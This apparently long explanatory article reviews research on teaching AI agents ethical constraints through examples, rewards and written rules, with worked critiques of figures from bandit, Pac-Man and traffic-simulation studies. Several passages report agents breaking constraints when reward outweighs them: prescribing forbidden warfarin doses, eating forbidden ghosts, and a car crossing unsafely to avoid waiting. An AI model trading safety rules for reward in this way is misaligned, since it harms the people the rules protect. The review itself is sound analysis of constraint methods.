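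The 63% result is ordinary for warfarin dosing. In *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, Xiao (2019) tested several methods on 4,386 complete records from the public dataset. A linear bandit was right 64.8% of the time and a standard clinical formula 65.3%, but giving everyone a medium dose was right 61.6% of the time. In the larger set that Bastani and Bayati used, a medium dose was correct for only 54% of patients. The IBM experiment is more informative about constraints than about prescribing warfarin.

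### More lessons, more violations

With Thompson sampling as the teaching method, extra lessons eventually made the warfarin agent much worse. These are the violations at σ = 0.25:

| Lessons | Thompson sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 765 | 180 |
| 50,000 | 2,705 | 183 |
| 75,000 | 4,752 | 164 |
| 100,000 | 4,714 | 170 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues do not discuss this. It is especially odd because at σ = 0, with 100,000 lessons, the agent taught by Thompson sampling made 86 violations, compared with 143 for the one taught at random. It seems to have learned when to withhold the drug, but giving reward a quarter of the weight overrode what it had learned.

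One explanation fits these numbers, but it is an untested inference. As Thompson sampling learns, it stops proposing warfarin for patients with both features but keeps proposing it for patients with one or neither, and the teacher always approves those proposals. The model gradually learns that neither feature lowers the score by itself. Because it can only add up separate effects, it then predicts that the two together lower the score little, and the score for a forbidden dose slowly rises toward the score for "no dose".

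At σ = 0, the agent still withholds the drug because even a tiny gap in the scores is enough. At σ = 0.25, the gap must be at least 0.25 × 0.633/0.75, or about 0.21, to outweigh the average patient's expected reward. Random lessons would prevent the drift because they keep including patients with both features.

The problem is hard to see in the paper's text, which quotes the wrong figure. It reports that with 50,000 examples, the σ = 0.25 agent made 1,500 mistakes in 20,000 trials and all the other agents made "nearly 20,000". The table lists 2,705 mistakes for the σ = 0.25 agent, and the 1,500 appears to come from the row for 5,000 examples. The agents with higher σ made about 5,000 mistakes, and the one with σ = 0 made 93. No agent could have made nearly 20,000 mistakes if the constraint applied to only a quarter of patients.

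The text also describes this agent as performing on par with the mask. Their regret was almost equal (0.522 and 0.528), but the agent's 2,705 forbidden prescriptions should have lowered its regret by about 0.086, so it must have lost roughly that much by choosing worse doses for patients who were allowed the drug. Random teaching did far better with the same number of lessons, with 183 violations and a regret of 0.523.

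### Invented constraints and tireless teachers

Both experiments used real data about people, but a program taught the agent, answering up to 100,000 questions consistently. In the film test, each user was a separate arm, so a lesson about one teenager didn't carry over to another. With random teaching, 100,000 lessons come to about 1,000 per user. Since there were only 200 teaching films, each pairing of film and user came up about five times. The repeats added no new facts, but they made the agent's random draws less erratic, which may be why violations kept falling.

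Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the teacher in the earlier film demonstration as a parent who "answers a few queries". The case closest to this in the conference paper used 5,000 lessons, or about 50 per user. With random teaching and σ = 0.25, 258 of 50,000 recommendations violated the constraints, about one in 200. A parent could plausibly answer 50 questions, and many might accept that violation rate.

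The film constraints were also much simpler than the ones that motivated the method. A parent could fill in the ten boxes for a child's age group in a minute, and the system could then apply them as a mask and never break them. The agent could not have learned a limit like "too much violence", because its only information about each film was its genre labels, which could be the same for a mild action film and a bloody one.

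Finally, the tables report averages over five runs without any measure of spread. An average of 4.6 violations means 23 in total, and all of them could have come from a single run. The average of 2,705 on warfarin could combine runs where the agent followed the constraints with runs where it prescribed the drug to almost everyone, so a doctor would need to know how bad the worst run was before trusting the average.

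## Does the idea extend to sequences of actions, and can it guarantee compliance?

The IBM group extended the idea to sequences of actions with an agent that learned from examples to avoid eating ghosts in Pac-Man. The agent ate very few, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will eat none. Later researchers came closer to a guarantee by writing down the most important rules and checking every action against them.

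BCTS treats each choice as separate. Recommending a cartoon today doesn't change which films the service can recommend tomorrow. But a car that enters a junction too fast may have no safe option a second later, so an agent that acts in sequence has to consider where each action leads as well as whether the action is allowed.

### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues (2018) forbade a Pac-Man agent to eat ghosts, but conveyed this rule only through examples. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots for 10 points each. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, colliding with a ghost loses 500 and ends the game, and each step loses 1. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a short time, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

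Their agent learns two policies. It learns the reward policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, playing the game and adjusting to the score. This policy averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 games.

The constraint policy comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The algorithm searched for weights on four features of 100 demonstration games (dots eaten, ghosts eaten, wins and losses) that would lead a player to behave like the demonstrator. Such an algorithm can return several sets of weights, and the designer picks one by inspecting the behavior it produces. The chosen weights were about +0.003 for a dot and −0.971 for a ghost. A policy trained on them averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

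The demonstrations came from a program, not a person. The researchers trained it to play with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They also made "ghosts eaten" one of the four features, so the algorithm only had to learn that this feature mattered.

A contextual bandit, which the researchers call the orchestrator, then combines the policies. Its two arms are the policies themselves. At every step it picks one, and that policy chooses Pac-Man's move. The orchestrator learns from this reward:

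λ × (constraint reward + γ × constraint value of the next position) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + γ × game value of the next position)

The value of a position is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards discounted by γ. A bandit can use these values to take the sequence of actions into account. When the weight λ is 1, the agent follows only the constraint, and when λ is 0, it follows only the game score, which is the reverse of how σ works in BCTS.

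Like BCTS, the agent switched abruptly. Up to λ = 0.215 it ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation explains where it switched. The researchers scaled the learned weights to about the size of the game's rewards, which made the constraint penalty for eating a ghost roughly 930 points. Eating a ghost earns 200 points in the game, so the penalty and reward cancel out at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18. The actual switch came slightly higher, perhaps because the orchestrator also counts future rewards.

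At moderate settings above the switch, the orchestrator learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward policy otherwise. This makes sense, since Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts. The pattern was also easy to find, because the orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest scared ghost.

A weakness of this pattern is that the reward policy learned to earn points by eating ghosts, so it may steer Pac-Man to a power pellet and leave the constraint policy to act when he is surrounded by ghosts he must not eat. Eating the pellet is allowed, but it can lead to a position where every move breaks the rule.

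### Why use two policies?

*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account the team presented at IJCAI, gives several reasons not to use the constraint policy all the time, even though it plays well and eats almost no ghosts. People who are good at showing how to obey a constraint may be poor at earning reward, and an agent that mixes the policies might outperform all of them. Some situations may be too dangerous or costly to demonstrate.

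Pac-Man is a weak test of these arguments. The demonstrator was an expert player, and the constraint policy already scored 93% of the 1,370-point maximum possible without eating ghosts, so the orchestrator had little room to improve on it. A better test would use demonstrators who follow the rule but play badly.

The researchers could also have added the two reward functions together and trained a single policy on the result. They kept the policies separate so that an observer could see which one was acting at any moment. This is an advantage over a single policy, but the explanation it provides is limited. An observer can see that the constraint policy has taken over, but not what rule it is following or why it rejected a move.

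### A supervisor that checks every move

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues object that the Pac-Man agent's ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that the agent does not justify its choices, and that it might become much less transparent with more rules.

They also have broader objections to teaching ethics through rewards and penalties. Training makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. It is poorly suited to the complications of ethical reasoning, such as conflicting rules and exceptions. Even a slight rule change requires retraining the agent. This last objection applies only partly to the IBM design, which could keep its reward policy but would need new demonstrations, a new constraint policy and a retrained orchestrator.

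Their alternative leaves the trained agent unchanged and puts a logic program between it and the game. Before each move, the agent sends this supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves. The supervisor contains the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts", plus definitions that connect the rule to the game. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid, and the agent chooses the one it rates highest from the rest. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it follows minus the number it breaks, and allows the one with the highest score.

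The logic is "defeasible", meaning that one rule can override another. A programmer can therefore add an exception without rewriting the original rule or retraining the agent.

Neufeld and colleagues used the same maze and ran 100 games per test. They tried the supervisor on a "hungry" agent, which had learned to eat scared ghosts, and a "safe" one, which had learned to avoid all ghosts.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
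|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, unsupervised | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Hungry, supervised | 92% | 1,211.67 | 0 |
| Safe, unsupervised | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.05 |
| Safe, supervised | 89% | 1,193.39 | 0.03 |

The supervisor stopped the hungry agent from eating ghosts, and the agent did not need retraining. The agent's score fell because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but it won slightly more games. The IBM constraint policy scored somewhat higher (1,268.52) and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, so the two approaches performed about equally well.

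The zero in the table isn't guaranteed, though, because the supervisor ensures only that Pac-Man chooses an allowed move when there is one. It checks one move at a time and doesn't plan ahead, so Pac-Man can get trapped in a corridor between two scared ghosts, where every available move might mean eating one. In a later batch of 1,000 games, the supervised hungry agent ate 43 ghosts.

The group could prevent the traps by also forbidding Pac-Man to eat power pellets. It then ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them, partly because the agent had learned to play without the new rule. When the supervisor blocked its preferred route, it sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it.

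Writing the rules correctly was also harder than it looked. In a "vegetarian" version, only blue ghosts were off limits. Pac-Man could still eat one by reaching a power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, because the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move. The supervisor's log helped the researchers find this case, and they added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from places where it could happen. A learned policy offers no such log of broken rules, but in a hospital or on a road, developers might not discover a missing rule until someone is injured.

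Pac-Man is also a favorable test for the supervisor, because its one rule can be stated in a sentence and the program can detect everything needed to check it. The supervisor can't enforce a limit that nobody can define, such as "too much violence", and that remains the IBM group's main argument for using examples.

### Written rules for some norms, examples for others

A system can also use both. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into mandatory ones, which people write down, and social ones, which a program learns from data. This addresses the question Rossi and Mattei had left open of how to combine constraints that take different forms. If the agent chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent may break a learned norm, but the system penalizes it.

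The system penalizes departures from the norms through a "reputation" score between 0 and 1. The score drops as soon as the agent departs from the norms and recovers gradually while the agent behaves well, at a rate set by a parameter called α. The system multiplies each positive reward by the current reputation and makes each negative reward more negative as reputation falls. At a reputation of 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 5 and a reward of −1 becomes −1.5.

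In a small example, an agent could reach a goal worth 100 points by cutting across a lawn or by walking around it. When reputation recovered in four steps, the most direct route across the lawn was worth 86 points and the route around it 67. When recovery took eight steps, a route that crossed less of the lawn was still better than walking around, at 73 points. At nine steps its value fell to 27, and walking around became the best choice. Using reputation avoids a fixed weight between reward and norms, but the agent still switches suddenly from crossing the lawn to walking around it, at a recovery time that the designer has to find.

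The main test used a traffic simulator. A car had to cross a busy junction while following two written rules, which were to obey a 50 km/h speed limit and to give way to traffic with priority. The car learned normal acceleration and braking from the recorded speeds of simulated drivers.

| Driver | Time to cross | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 21.7–22.5 seconds | Slowed and waited at the junction |
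| Written and learned norms | About 22.5 seconds | Waited for a similar time |
| Written rules only | About 15 seconds | Accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 16 seconds | Crossed without waiting |

The car with only written rules drove legally but aggressively. The car with only learned norms accelerated like the other drivers, then broke a safety rule because waiting would have reduced its reward. In BCTS, a large enough reward likewise outweighs the learned constraint. With both kinds of norm, the car's speed differed from the simulated drivers' by an average of only 0.8 km/h.

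The close match is less impressive than it seems because Varys and colleagues tried several values of α before finding one that worked, and the simulator produced the "human" drivers. The difference between the car and these drivers was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), but that doesn't prove they drove the same way.

The protection against breaking written rules is stronger because the system replaces any action that breaks one, regardless of what the car has learned. This still requires the rules to be right and a permitted action to exist. A film service could similarly use a fixed rule to block films above a certain age rating and a parent's examples for everything else.

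### When people accept a broken rule

People don't always want strict compliance, and Rossi's later work has concentrated on exceptions. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues, including Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia, asked people about cutting in line. This was part of the 2019 plan with MIT to study how people switch between ethical theories.

The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. There were 25 situations in total, and each person judged a set of them at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one deli situation, a customer had dropped a spoon and needed a new one. In another, a customer wanted to buy a second soda. People also estimated how much each person in the line would gain or lose, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

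The answers didn't follow a simple rule. People disagreed to varying degrees about many of the cases, and "you may cut in if you don't want the main service" didn't explain the pattern. Of the estimates, the one about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with people's judgments. This fits contractualism, the family of ethical theories based on what rules people could agree on, though a correlation can't show how anyone reached a decision.

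Awad and colleagues proposed extending CP-nets to represent such judgments by adding variables for the situation and for how a person evaluates it. They acknowledged that exceptions are a problem for learned constraints as well as written rules, because a system that learns from examples will go wrong when an exception looks very different from those examples.

If some violations are acceptable, an agent needs to know how serious each one is. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), by Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, again including Rossi and Mattei, describes a method that learns this seriousness as a penalty. The paper criticizes the earlier Pac-Man system because its constraints can't be extracted and reused elsewhere, and because choosing between two policies may not give the best result on both goals together.

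The new method assumes that the agent already knows the ordinary reward, and it looks for what the demonstrations add:

constrained reward = known reward − learned penalty

The method assumes that a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, then finds the penalties that make the demonstrated paths most likely. If people keep taking a long way around a square, it infers that crossing that square carries a penalty. Because penalties and rewards have the same units, the agent can compare them directly, without a separate slider to weight one against the other.

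The tests used a nine-by-nine grid in which an agent lost 4 points for each straight move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The agent should therefore take up to twelve extra straight moves to avoid one violation. Constraints could apply to particular squares, moves or colors, and 10% of moves failed and went in a random direction. With 100 demonstrations, the method rarely inferred constraints that didn't exist.

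It also reused the constraints it had learned. The researchers trained it on one grid with 50 demonstrations, then gave it 50 more on a new layout. Across 50 new grids, agents that kept the earlier constraints learned faster and earned more reward than those that started from scratch. The Pac-Man agent, by contrast, would have needed a new constraint policy.

However, a missed constraint is more worrying than an invented one. Glazier and colleagues left missed constraints out of their main measure because no method can learn that a square is forbidden if every demonstration avoids it by chance. That is a reasonable way to score an algorithm, but in practice a system could miss a parent's rule against horror films because the parent's examples happened not to include any.

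### Beyond a weighted average

An agent that has learned the penalties could still balance them against its goal in different ways. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) compares a weighted average with a psychological model of choice, in which a person's attention moves back and forth at random between the goal and the constraints as a preference builds up.

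The two can lead to different choices. Suppose a policy that cares only about the goal gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle action is a compromise, and people often favor compromises. Its weighted average is always 1/3, and at least one of the other actions scores as high or higher, so no weight can make it the only top-scoring action. Likewise, BCTS can pass over a film that is fairly good on both counts, whatever the value of σ.

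In 100 random grids, with 200 demonstrations for each, the psychological model found shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than the weighted average. A program generated all the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether the model makes the trade-offs people would make. Glazier and colleagues planned to run experiments with people and to build a system with both quick and deliberate decision-makers.

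Rossi and others had proposed such a system in 2021 under the name SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". It has a fast solver that relies on experience, a slow one that reasons step by step, and a controller that chooses between them, much as the orchestrator does in Pac-Man. According to *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026), the design has succeeded at planning problems and at navigating grids with constraints, and the slow solver's solutions can train the fast one. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) applies it to language models, with an ordinary model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. In that paper, the slow solver is meant to make answers correct and reliable, rather than to make the system follow a parent's or a society's rules.
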